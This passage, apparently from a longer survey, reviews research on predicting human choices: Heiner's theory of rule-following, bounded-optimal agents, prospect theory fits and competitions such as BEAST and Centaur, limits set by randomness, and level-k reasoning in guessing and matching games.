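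The vendor can sell the same thing every day or follow a private forecast of the weather. If the forecast is right with probability r in either kind of weather, following it earns 3r a day on average. Always selling ice cream earns 3 times the share of sunny days, also as a daily average. The table gives the vendor's best policy and its average earnings.

| Share of sunny days | Forecast right 80% of the time | Forecast right 60% of the time |
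|---|---|---|
| 90% | always ice cream, 2.7 | always ice cream, 2.7 |
| 70% | follow the forecast, 2.4 | always ice cream, 2.1 |
| 50% | follow the forecast, 2.4 | always newspapers, 2.0 |

Less settled weather makes neither vendor more predictable. The good forecaster becomes harder to predict. The poor forecaster sells ice cream every day if at least two days in three are sunny, and newspapers every day otherwise.

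Heiner gets a different result because he assumes that unsettled conditions also make an agent's judgement worse. In a 1986 essay, he treated uncertainty as arising from both the agent's perception and its environment. For example, a vendor whose forecasts are right 80% of the time in a settled climate might be right only 60% of the time in a changeable one. On this assumption, Langlois and Miceli think it most plausible that behaviour is predictable in stable surroundings, less predictable in moderately changeable ones, and predictable again when the surroundings change too much for the agent to keep up.

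They show that even this pattern can fail. Suppose the vendor has no newspapers to sell. If 90% of days are sunny and the forecast is right 95% of the time, the vendor should follow the forecast. If sunny days fall to 70% and the forecast's accuracy to 65%, the vendor should always sell ice cream. If they fall further, to 50% and 55%, the vendor should follow the forecast again. The forecast gets worse throughout, yet the vendor's behaviour becomes regular and then irregular again. An observer has to know how fast the agent's judgement deteriorates to predict even the direction of the change.

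In a published comment, Richard Bookstaber and Joseph Langsam (1985) questioned the formula itself. They argued, as Langlois and Miceli report, that the chance p of an action being right should depend on the agent's perception as well as on the environment. A change in perception would then affect both sides of the reliability condition, so an observer could not assume that sharper perception simply allows more actions. Heiner extended the theory to legal precedent in 1986 and then to behaviour over time in *The origin of predictable dynamic behavior* (1989).

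Langlois and Miceli note that the same calculation applies to an agent who can pay to find out the true state of the world. If a perfect weather report costs 1, a vendor who buys it every evening earns 2 whatever the weather, just as with newspapers. But this vendor switches between ice cream and umbrellas as often as the weather changes. The vendor's fixed rule is to buy the report, so someone who sees only the stall may notice no regularity.

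### Evidence from financial markets

Markets are a natural place to look for rule-following because traders face a difficult problem. Kaen and Rosenman (1986), in *Predictable Behavior in Financial Markets*, presented evidence that they took to support Heiner's hypothesis. Regular price patterns would be surprising because traders who notice one can profit from it, and their trades should remove it.

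Conlisk lists many such patterns, including slow reversals in stock prices and predictable movements at the ends of weeks and around holidays. But he classes them as confounded evidence, because researchers test the assumption that traders are rational together with other assumptions about the market. If a prediction fails, any of these assumptions could be wrong, including the one about rationality.

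Economists also disagree about where longer patterns come from. Earlier studies of long-term dependence in stock indices had reached conflicting results. Nawrocki (1995), in *R/S Analysis and Long Term Dependence in Stock Market Indices*, found persistent dependence and attributed it to the general economic cycle. If that explanation is right, prices can follow a pattern without traders using simple rules.

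Heiner's thesis is about individual agents, so price patterns can't test it directly. If a stock tends to fall on Fridays, a few funds may be selling every Friday, or every trader may be slightly more likely to sell then. A direct test would require records of individual traders' decisions and of the information they had.

### Finding the best program for a limited agent

Heiner's condition takes an agent's reliability as given. Later researchers started from the agent's limits and worked out how it should decide, as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian did in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). According to a summary of *Resource-rational analysis*, a program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine can run would make it perform better. Because this standard applies to the whole program, a bounded-optimal agent can still make individual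 choices that are plainly wrong.

In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) give the example of a person who is asked whether a number is prime. The person wins $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one and gets $1 for passing. Someone without a computer would probably pass on all but the easy numbers, which vary from person to person. An observer who considered only the person's wish for money might instead predict a correct answer every time.

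*Resource-rational analysis*, by the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, turned the idea into a method for studying people. A researcher specifies the problem a person faces and the person's limits, derives the best way to solve the problem within those limits, and compares the result with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

Resource-rational analysis still relies on optimisation, but it takes into account the resources used in thinking. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) cites the economist Roy Radner's distinction between models of this kind, which are otherwise standard, and models that depart from optimisation more radically. Finding the best program for a limited mind may be harder than the problem the program is meant to solve, so an agent that can't find the best act has no obvious way to find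 the best program. Evolution or practice might supply a good program, but an observer who assumes it is the best can mispredict an agent that uses another adequate one.

### Two limits behind the same bias

People often give too much weight to the evidence they hear first. Halpern and colleagues show that this can result from a small cost of taking in information. Suppose a reader must decide whether a defendant is guilty, and each item in the file has a 70% chance of pointing to the correct verdict. If reading an item costs one twentieth of the reward for a correct verdict, the reader does best to stop reading as soon as one side is two items ahead.

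This policy can also lead people to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose one reader starts out leaning towards guilt, as if they had already read one item suggesting it, and a second leans equally towards innocence. The first item in the file suggests guilt and the next two suggest innocence. The first reader stops after one item and convicts, while the second reads all three and acquits.

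The economist Andrea Wilson derived the same biases from limited memory. In her model, as Halpern and colleagues present it, an agent receives many signals about an unchanging fact and then makes one decision at an unpredictable time. The agent can't keep a full count of the signals because it has only a fixed number of memory states. Wilson found that the best arrangement puts these states in a line, from most convinced of one answer to most convinced of the other. The agent ignores all but the strongest kind of signal for each answer. At either end of the line, it is very unlikely to move back when a contrary signal arrives.

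For example, two jurors might each have five memory states, numbered from 0 (firmly innocent) to 4 (firmly guilty). The first starts in state 1 and the second in state 2. Early evidence of innocence moves the first to 0 and the second to 1. Strong evidence of guilt may then move the second all the way to 4, while the first is likely to stay at 0, so they may reach opposite verdicts after the same trial.

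An observer who sees only that early evidence influences a person more than later evidence can't tell whether the person finds reading effortful or has a limited memory. The difference matters once conditions change, because a reader who has stopped reading will miss any later evidence, however strong. But a juror with limited memory who has a one in ten chance of leaving state 0 at each strong contrary signal has an 88% chance of having left it at least once after twenty of them.

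Changing the stakes would also help separate these limits. If the reward for a correct verdict doubles but reading takes the same effort, the reader should continue until one side is three items ahead. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* similarly predicts that people will classify outcomes more coarsely when the stakes are low or they have to decide quickly. But in Heiner's formula, doubling both the gain and the loss doesn't change their ratio, so the best rule stays the same unless the higher stakes make the agent judge more carefully. Conlisk reports that incentives and practice usually reduce biases in experiments but rarely remove them. A forecaster can therefore expect larger rewards to weaken a rule of thumb, but can't be sure that people will abandon it.

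### Limits that produce noise

Wilson's juror also shows that a memory limit can make an agent less predictable. An agent with enough memory could wait for ten contrary signals before changing its mind. The juror can't count to ten, but it can leave state 0 with a one in ten chance at each such signal, so that it waits for ten on average. Unlike the mistakes in the logit choice rule, these random moves help the juror make better decisions.

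An observer who knows the juror's starting state, the rules for moving between states and every piece of evidence can still give only probabilities. After seven strong contrary signals, the juror has about a 48% chance of never having left state 0. Two jurors who start in the same state and hear the same evidence can reach different verdicts by chance.

Halpern and colleagues extended this kind of model to a world that occasionally changes. The agent repeatedly chooses between a safe option that yields nothing and a risky one that gains 1 in good conditions and loses 1 in bad. It gets signals about conditions only when it takes the risk, so after switching to the safe option it has to try the risky one again from time to time. In one test, conditions had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing each round. A simple design with five memory states averaged more than 0.4 a round, compared with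 a maximum of 0.5 for an agent always told the true conditions.

Versions of this agent with more than five states earned almost as much when they tried the risky option at the best rate for five states as when they used the best rate for their own number of states. An observer who knows that such an agent earns close to the maximum therefore can't tell exactly how often it tries the risky option, let alone when it will next do so.

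The design has some support from human choices. The economist Alvin Roth and the psychologists Ido Erev and Eyal Ert ran a contest for models that predict people's choices between a safe option and a risky one. In the winning model, people sometimes explore at random, usually repeat their last choice, and reconsider after a surprise by consulting a small sample of past results. Halpern and colleagues point out that their agents combine the same three behaviours. But they designed these agents after the contest, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been.

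### Whether these models predict or only fit

A researcher who can keep adding limits until a model matches the data will usually find a match. In *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, the philosopher Brendan Fleig-Goldstein (2026) defines a limit as any psychological factor that impairs performance at a task, so every agent does the best it can given its limits. He accepts the stronger conclusion that no observation could refute the claim that people are resource-rational, and that only claims about which limits they have can be tested.

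He nevertheless defends starting with an ideally rational model and adding limits one at a time, because a model with fewer limits is easier to refute. One forgotten item refutes the assumption that someone's memory is perfect. But if a researcher assumes a limit of unknown size, the assumption survives even when the person recalls every list correctly, since the limit may lie just beyond the longest list. An earlier paper, Fleig-Goldstein (2025), similarly treats optimal models as a means of gathering evidence about how people think.

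Fleig-Goldstein supports this advice with a theorem he credits to the philosopher Konstantin Genin (2018). Under certain conditions, a researcher can follow a method that eventually reaches the true account and never abandons it, and any such method always prefers the simplest account consistent with the data. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. It requires that gathering one piece of evidence never prevents the researcher from gathering another. Experiments on a single person often break this condition, because someone who has learned a list one way can't go back and learn it for the first time in another way. Fleig-Goldstein therefore recommends testing new people under each condition and studying general features of human thought instead of particular individuals' psychology. The method can establish that people have a certain memory limit without predicting what any one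 of them will do.

A model can also predict choices without explaining them. Centaur, a large machine-learning model trained on data from many behavioural experiments, can predict people's choices in a range of tasks without new training for each one. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) uses it to find choices that simpler, interpretable models of the mind predict poorly, then uses a language model to suggest changes to the interpretable model based on these failures. If Centaur predicts a person's choices well where a model of limited memory does not, the choices contain a regularity that the memory model does not capture, but the researcher still has to work out what causes it.

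## Choices between gambles: individuals and averages

Choices between gambles are a good test of how much known tendencies can predict. The experimenter states the prizes and probabilities, so an observer knows as much about the options as the person choosing. Researchers have recorded millions of these choices and know a good deal about how people depart from expected utility theory. An observer can use this knowledge to forecast a group's average choice closely. Forecasts of one person's next choice are much less accurate, and researchers disagree about how much these forecasts could improve.

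### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) combined several known tendencies. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they already have. A loss matters more to them than an equal gain, and each extra unit gained or lost matters slightly less than the one before. They also give too little weight to large probabilities and too much to small ones, so the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

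These tendencies can pull in opposite directions. Someone who considers paying a small fee for a 1% chance of a large prize may overrate the chance but also dislike losing the fee. To forecast the choice, an observer needs to know how strong each tendency is. Cumulative prospect theory, a version from 1992, supplies formulas for this. The value of a gain x is x^α, and the value of an equal loss is −k x^α, where k measures how much more losses matter. A probability p receives the weight

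w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If a gamble has one possible gain and one possible loss, its value is the sum of the two outcomes' values, each multiplied by its weight.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) fitted these formulas to choices by Israeli students, using the logit choice rule to turn values into probabilities. The best fit had α = 0.91, k = 1.14, γ = 0.84, δ = 0.83 and, for the logit rule, λ = 0.25. With these parameters, a gamble with even chances of winning 20 shekels and losing 10 has a value of about 2.7, the same as a certain gain of 3 shekels, although its average payoff is 5 shekels. The predicted chance that a person chooses this gamble is 66% when the alternative is nothing, 50% when it is a certain 3 shekels, and 27% when it is a certain 8.

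The strength of the tendencies varies between studies. The figures above imply that people treat a 1% chance as if it were about 1.7%. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) fitted the same weighting formula to valuations by students in Zurich. By their estimates, the students treated a 1% chance as if it were about 4.3%. An observer who had seen only one of these studies would have correctly predicted that people in the other overrate small chances, but would have misjudged by how much.

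### The same pair twice

People often choose differently when they face the same pair of gambles again. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (1994), the economists John Hey and Chris Orme gave 80 people the same 100 pairs on two occasions. About a quarter of the second answers differed from the first. Prospect theory without the logit rule implies no reversals, because it assigns each gamble the same value both times.

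A reversal rate of one in four limits how accurately a forecaster who knows only the person and the pair can predict choices. Suppose a person takes their favoured option with probability q each time, independently. They will then choose differently on the two occasions with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 25% when q is about 85%. A forecaster who knew the person's favourite in every pair would be right about 85% of the time. If the person is instead perfectly consistent on half the pairs and equally likely to choose either option on the rest, the reversal rate is again 25%, but the best forecaster is right only 75% of the time. Any other mixture with the same reversal rate gives a limit between these two figures, provided the person's leanings don't change between the occasions.

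If people who are offered the same gamble twice change their choices independently of one another, the changes mostly cancel out in a large group, so the share who take the gamble can be nearly the same both times.

Noise can also look like a change in preferences. In a well-known type of experiment, people choose between a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize and one with a low chance of a large prize, and also state what each bet is worth to them. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, and some psychologists have concluded that people have no stable preferences and construct them for each task. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues point out in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) that stable preferences can produce the same pattern. If everyone slightly prefers the safer bet, they might choose it 80% of the time but price it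 higher only 60% of the time, because pricing is a noisier task.

O'Donoghue and colleagues examined 747 experiments and found that 80–90% were consistent with stable preferences. They had more detailed data for 424 of these, in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. When they also assumed that preferences and noise follow bell curves, they rejected stability in about 80% of the 84 groups they tested. But people were more cautious in choices than in valuations, as textbooks predict, in only about half the groups, and less cautious in the rest. When one option was a certain amount, choices tended to be more cautious if the gamble had two possible outcomes and less cautious if it had three.

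### Completeness and restrictiveness

A forecast can be wrong because the model is poor or because the model's inputs don't contain enough information. Fudenberg and colleagues separate these causes with a measure called completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

A model's completeness is the share of the possible reduction in error that it achieves. The possible reduction is the gap between the error of a naive forecast and that of the best possible rule using the same inputs as the model. Suppose an observer forecasts the probability that a person will take a gamble, and the error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the person takes the gamble and 0 otherwise. Always forecasting 50% gives an error of 0.25. If the model's average error is 0.13 and the best possible rule's is 0.10, the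 model reduces error by 0.12 out of a possible 0.15, so its completeness is 80%. A model with a completeness of 100% would still have an average error of 0.10.

The Zurich data consist of 8,906 valuations by 179 students, who each considered the same 50 gambles. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the best achievable error by forecasting each valuation with the average of other valuations of the same gamble. Their baseline forecast was the gamble's average payoff.

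| Forecast | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average valuation of the same gamble | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory removes 95% of the error that any rule using only prizes and probabilities could remove, but only 35% of the total error. Students value the same gamble differently, so a rule that gives everyone the same forecast must often be wrong. A better formula would hardly help, but information about the individual students might. The result may not carry over to more complicated gambles, since all 50 had two possible outcomes.

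A known tendency can also leave much of the predictable variation unexplained. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to make up random sequences of eight coin flips, then tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. People tend to alternate too often, but the best model of this tendency explained only 24% of the predictable variation, so the same data contained other regularities that the model missed.

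A theory can fit well just because it is flexible. One with a separate adjustable number for each gamble would fit any answers to those gambles perfectly but give no forecast for a new gamble. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) introduces a measure called restrictiveness to assess this problem. Researchers generate many sets of made-up answers, fit the theory to each set, and compare the remaining error with that of a naive rule. If the theory fits nearly all the made-up answers, it is not restrictive, and its fit to real answers is little evidence for it.

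*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) shows that counting a theory's adjustable numbers is a poor substitute for this test. Cueva simulated noisy valuations of 50 gambles by agents who follow expected utility theory, then compared that theory with a rival based on probability weighting. Each theory had two adjustable numbers. In expected utility theory, both affect the curvature of utility, while in the rival, one changes the curvature of the weighting function and the other its height. The rival could therefore often fit the noisy data better than the true theory. Two standard criteria that penalise theories only for how many adjustable numbers they have selected the true theory in 48% of simulations. A criterion that also accounts for how many different patterns each theory could fit selected it in 99%.

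Forecasters who haven't seen any choices by a group have to take their parameter values from earlier studies. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tested this approach on the Zurich gambles that offered gains. With typical values from the literature, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted to the data. Expected utility theory kept 85%, though it started from a lower figure. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people dislike outcomes that fall short of what they expected, kept only 3%. Einsiedler also found that the theories' formulas alone excluded little conceivable behaviour, and that the parameter values from the literature excluded most of the rest.

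### Forecasting average choices

Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and colleagues tested forecasts of new choices in open competitions in 2015 and 2018. The 2018 data contained 694,500 choices by 926 people, mostly students, from 270 pairs of gambles. Each person faced 30 pairs and chose 25 times from each. From the sixth choice on, they saw the outcomes of both options after choosing. Entrants trained their models on 210 of the pairs and submitted their programs before seeing the other 60. The programs then forecast the share of people who would choose each option as the 25 rounds went on.

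The organisers converted each model's error into an equivalent number of observations. This is the number of people an observer would have to watch before the average of those people's behaviour predicted the next person's behaviour better than the model did. The winner scored 23.7. The best entry without machine learning came second with 22.7, while the only entry that used no psychological theory scored 15.2.

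The two leading entries both relied on BEAST, a model that had done best in 2015. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* describes BEAST as simulating 4,000 agents with different properties. Each agent estimates the average payoff of both options, adds the average of a few imagined outcomes, and adds random noise. To imagine each outcome, an agent may use the true probabilities, treat all outcomes as equally likely, consider only whether outcomes are gains or losses, or assume the worst outcome. An agent can mix these methods, and agents differ in how likely they are to use each. The forecast is the share of agents that choose each option.

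The winning program received BEAST's forecast and a list of features representing the separate tendencies behind it. When Plonsky and colleagues removed either one, the program became less accurate. The list of general tendencies therefore helped, but to reach its full accuracy the program also needed a model of how they combine.

Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with older models on 48 new pairs, using only choices that people made before seeing any outcomes. The priority heuristic in the table first compares the gambles' worst outcomes and stops if they differ enough. Otherwise, it compares the chances of those outcomes, then the best outcomes and their chances. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

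| Model | Typical error, percentage points | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 10 | 15.2 |
| Prospect theory with the logit rule | 14 | 7.2 |
| Prospect theory without the logit rule | 37 | 1.0 |
| Priority heuristic | 49 | 0.6 |

The last two models pick one option in each pair, so they in effect predict that everyone will choose it. If 60% of people choose the gamble, a model that correctly picks the more popular option is still off by 40 percentage points. Adding the logit rule to prospect theory cuts the typical error by more than half without changing how it ranks the options. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because BEAST's numbers came from a larger set of choices, including some that people made after seeing outcomes.

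In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) reported larger online experiments covering roughly ten thousand pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks that had to keep the form of an existing theory but could learn, for example, any probability weighting curve. According to *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), the 2021 neural version of prospect theory predicts people's preferred option with 82.33% accuracy on these data, and a formula found by automated search reaches 82.4%. The scores are so similar that both may be close to the limit for these data. With only about 50 choices per pair, chance partly determines which option is more popular when a pair is nearly even.

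A forecast that works in one setting can also fail in another because the amount of noise differs. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* found that the online participants' choices were closer to an even split than those of people in the laboratory, even when one gamble was clearly better. The online participants probably chose more carelessly, which in the logit rule means the same tendencies with a lower λ. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) have since reported more success in moving between settings. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, the published version of the competition study, found that the winning model forecast choices in new experimental settings well and beat neural networks trained on extensive data.

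The BEAST model explains more than 90% of the variance, across pairs of gambles, in the share of people who choose a given option. Srivastava and Sifar (2022), in *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, find this surprising because single choices between gambles are so variable. Averaging accounts for at least part of the high figure, because most individual variation cancels out in those shares.

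### Forecasting one person's next choice

The 2018 competition had a separate contest for forecasting individuals. The organisers chose 30 people and hid each person's choices in five pairs of gambles. Entrants could see 625 other choices by each person, and the choices of at least 90 other people in the same five pairs. The simplest forecast was that each person would behave like the average of those others. None of the twelve entries beat this forecast, and the winner used almost the same method.

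The best model may also depend on whose choices are being forecast. A comparison of 58 models on individuals' choices found that a variant of cumulative prospect theory did best, although BEAST had done best on choices averaged across people. *Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024) repeated the comparison with BEAST included. Prospect theory did better on gambles that researchers had carefully constructed. BEAST matched or beat it on randomly generated gambles when the models had no data on the people whose choices they were forecasting.

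Centaur (2025) is a large language model trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. It receives the instructions and a participant's earlier choices, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. Its developers also reported that people took longer over choices for which Centaur's predictions were less certain, so that uncertainty partly reflects how hard people found the choice.

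Centaur's critics mostly dispute what these forecasts show about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could in principle fit data from any source, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same choices in different ways, so matching people's choices is not evidence of thinking as they do. These are convincing objections to the claim that Centaur explains human thought, but they don't undermine its forecasts. Once trained, a model that could fit almost anything can still make a definite forecast, which a new participant's choices can prove wrong. But Centaur lacks restrictiveness, so its good fit shows little about which kinds of behaviour people would never display.

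A more recent study, Aguiar's *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026), found that a person's own history can help a great deal in predicting their choices. It used data on 1,000 American adults who had each completed 26 price lists. A price list is a series of choices between two options, one of which gets better from row to row. The row where a person switches shows how they value the options. The lists covered risk, losses, delayed payments and sharing money with others. Aguiar hid a person's answers in one of these areas and forecast them with a tabular foundation model, a general-purpose program that fills in missing entries in a table without new training. The program used the person's answers in the other areas and 100 other people's answers to the hidden list.

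The model's average error on people set aside for testing was 17% smaller than that of a forecast based on the population median. The improvement disappeared when Aguiar shuffled the histories between people, so it came from the links between one person's different choices. The model's predictions were within two rows of the actual switch for 71% of answers, compared with 40% for the median.

Aguiar's result seems to conflict with the 2018 contest, in which using a person's history gave entrants no advantage over using the average. One possible reason is that a switching row contains more information than a single choice, which shows only which of two options a person preferred at the time. Another is that most of the people whose choices entrants predicted were students in their twenties, while Aguiar's data came from a broad sample of adults, for whom a forecast based on the typical person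 left more room for improvement.

### Randomness or missing information

The error that remains after all this could come from real randomness or from causes that nobody measured. Suppose someone who can't decide between two gambles glances at their watch and takes the riskier one if the second hand is on an even number. These choices look like fair coin flips to an observer who can't see the watch, and no model of the gambles or the person could predict them correctly more than half the time, even though an observer who sees the watch can predict every one.

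In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden patterns of this kind in 169,376 games played by 1,392 people. In each game, players chose between two slot machines with different average payouts. The researchers dictated the first four choices, to control what players knew about the machines, and then gave them either one free choice or six. With six, players can benefit from trying the machine that looks worse, because what they learn can guide their later choices. Players' first free choices were more variable in these longer games.

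The researchers reasoned that if the extra variability had a hidden pattern, flexible neural networks should find it and predict choices in long games almost as well as in short ones. A simple model fitted separately to each player correctly predicted 79.9% of first free choices in short games and 73.7% in long ones. Neural networks that received the player's identity averaged 81.9% and 75.9%. This was an improvement of about two percentage points in both kinds of game, so the gap between short and long games hardly changed. The gap also remained when the researchers looked only at each player's first game, or let the networks use what had happened in earlier games. Within long games, choices became more predictable as fewer choices were left.

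These results make it less likely that the simple model missed a pattern in the recorded data, and they fit the idea that people add randomness when exploring is useful. Wilson's juror, whose random moves between memory states improve its verdicts, shows why a limited agent might do so. But Luo and colleagues concede that the gap does not by itself establish irreducible randomness, so the paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports. The networks had no data on where players were looking or whether they were bored or alert. If such things affect choices more when players have less reason to stick with the better-looking machine, they would produce the same gap without any randomness. An earlier study repeated identical games, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the player may have changed between repetitions.

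Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that any claim about what is unpredictable depends on the information the forecaster used. They divide error into a part that better data, measurement or models could remove and a part that comes from inherent randomness. The second part can't be measured because nobody can tell when the first is gone. Fudenberg and colleagues' best achievable error fits this argument because they define it as the lowest error possible with a particular set of inputs. In the Zurich data, the lowest possible error for a forecaster who knows only the prizes and probabilities would probably fall if the forecaster also knew which student was answering.

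Yan and Rahal accept that some outcomes may be truly random and that some data may be impossible to collect, so their argument doesn't imply that people's choices are predictable in principle. A forecaster who can't get the missing information faces the same limit whether or not the choice is random. The distinction matters mainly to researchers deciding what to measure next. Luo and colleagues suggest recording eye movements, fidgeting, pupil size and heart rate. If these measurements made long games as predictable as short ones, that would show the gap was due to missing information. If they made no difference, randomness would become more plausible, but some other unmeasured cause could still be responsible.

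## First moves in unfamiliar games

In the gamble experiments, the experimenter stated the probabilities. In a game, the value of an action depends on what somebody else does, and a player who is new to both the game and the opponent has no past play to learn from. Economists call the choices such players make initial play. These choices are often far from equilibrium, but they still follow strong regularities.

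### The guessing game

In one game, each member of a group names a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50 and says 33. A player who expects everyone else to say 33 says 22, and one who expects 22 says 15. A fully rational player has no reason to name a number above 67, because two thirds of the average can't be higher than that. If everyone knows this, nobody has a reason to go above 44, then 30, and so on until everyone says 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

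In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play this game for a prize of 20 German marks, then about $13. Their average guess in the first round was 36.7. Nobody guessed 0, and 6% guessed below 10. Almost half chose a number near 33 or 22, with few guesses in between, and 10% guessed above 67. The best guess was about 25, so a player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost.

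Nagel also ran the game with other fractions. In the table, a level-1 guess is the best reply to random guessing, and a level-2 guess is the best reply to level-1 guesses.

| Target, as a multiple of the average | Level-1 guess | Level-2 guess | Equilibrium | Average first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25 | 12.5 | 0 | 27.1 |
| 2/3 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 0 | 36.7 |
| 4/3 | 66.7 | 88.9 | everyone 0 or everyone 100 | 60.1 |

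An observer who assumed that people think one or two steps ahead could have predicted that guesses would fall when the fraction dropped from two thirds to a half. The equilibrium guess is 0 in both versions, so it gives no reason to expect this change. The average is fairly close to the level-1 guess in both, but that doesn't mean most people made that guess. In the two-thirds game, some guessed much lower and others guessed numbers that could never be the target.

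### Levels of reasoning

Level-k models turn this pattern into a general forecasting method. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, usually at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. The forecaster estimates how many players are at each level and adds up their predicted choices.

A level-2 player in this model thinks that everyone else is at level 1, which is a crude belief. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which the economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, players expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The share of players at level k is

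f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ (tau) is the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. A level-2 player then thinks that two in five of the others guess at random and three in five say 33. The player expects an average of 40 and says 27 instead of 22. Even a player who thinks many steps ahead says about 22, because the random guessers never drop out of the calculation.

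A guess doesn't show how well a player can reason. A game theorist who expects the others to guess at random should say 33, just as a novice who can reason only one step would. *Measuring higher-order rationality with belief control* identifies this as the difficulty in judging strategic ability from choices alone, since sophisticated players may have good reasons to expect others not to play the equilibrium. One remedy is to study the reasoning directly, as in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), where researchers classify the messages that teammates exchange. An observer who has only the choices can still use the fitted levels to forecast play in similar games, but can't tell whether a player would think further against a stronger opponent.

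### Changing one player's payoff

The economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested equilibrium by changing payoffs in ways that should not affect it (*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, 2001). They started with matching pennies, a game like the penalty kick. One player chooses Top or Bottom, and the other chooses Left or Right. The first player earns 80 cents if the result is Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and 40 cents otherwise. The second player earns 40 cents when the first earns 80, and 80 when the first earns 40. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each of their actions half the time.

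Goeree and Holt then raised the first player's payoff for Top and Left to $3.20 and changed nothing else. In a mixed equilibrium, the first player has to choose Top just often enough to make the second player indifferent between Left and Right. The second player's payoffs haven't changed, so the first should still choose Top half the time, and only the second player's frequencies should change. In another version, Goeree and Holt cut the same payoff to $0.44.

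| First player's payoff for Top and Left | Top, in equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, in equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| $3.20 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| $0.44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

There were 25 people in each role. The second players came fairly close to equilibrium in all three versions, while the first players shifted almost completely towards whichever action had become better paid. That shift made sense given how their opponents played. In the $3.20 version, 16% of the second players chose Left, so Top earned the first players about 85 cents on average and Bottom about 74. Similar shifts appear when people play such games repeatedly.

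Level-k reasoning predicts both shifts. A level-1 first player expects Left half the time, so Top is worth $1.80 on average and Bottom $0.60. A level-2 second player expects Top and chooses Right. But a level-3 first player expects Right and chooses Bottom, so the forecast holds only if few people think that far.

Another explanation is that players make mistakes and allow for each other's. In a quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player uses the logit choice rule and correctly expects the others to do so. Let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Left. In the $3.20 version, with λ measured per dollar, two equations have to hold together:

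p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(3.2q − 0.4)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(0.4 − 0.8p)))

The brackets after λ contain the average advantage of Top over Bottom and of Left over Right, in dollars. The solutions are:

| λ | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 74% | 45% |
| 3 | 85% | 30% |
| 10 | 71% | 15% |
| without limit | 50% | 12.5% |

Unlike Nash equilibrium, the model predicts that the first player moves towards Top, because noisy second players choose Left more often than the 12.5% that would make Top and Bottom equally good. But 96% of people chose Top, while the model predicts at most about 85% for any value of λ if players care only about their own average earnings.

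Goeree and Holt found an even larger shift in the traveler's dilemma. Two players each claim an amount from 180 to 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who claimed more also pays a penalty to the other. If both claim the same amount, neither pays. With any penalty above 1 cent, each player wants to undercut the other slightly, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180. With a penalty of 180, nearly 80% of players claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. With a penalty of 5, about the same fraction claimed 300, and the average was 280.

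An observer could have forecast roughly these averages by assuming that people expect random claims. The best reply to random claims is 290 when the penalty is 5 and 180 when the penalty is 180. At the low penalty, each further level of reasoning lowers the claim by only 1, so a player would have to reach level 111 to make the equilibrium claim of 180. Equilibrium predicts behaviour well at the high penalty because players can reach it in a single step of reasoning.

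### Thousands of two-by-two games

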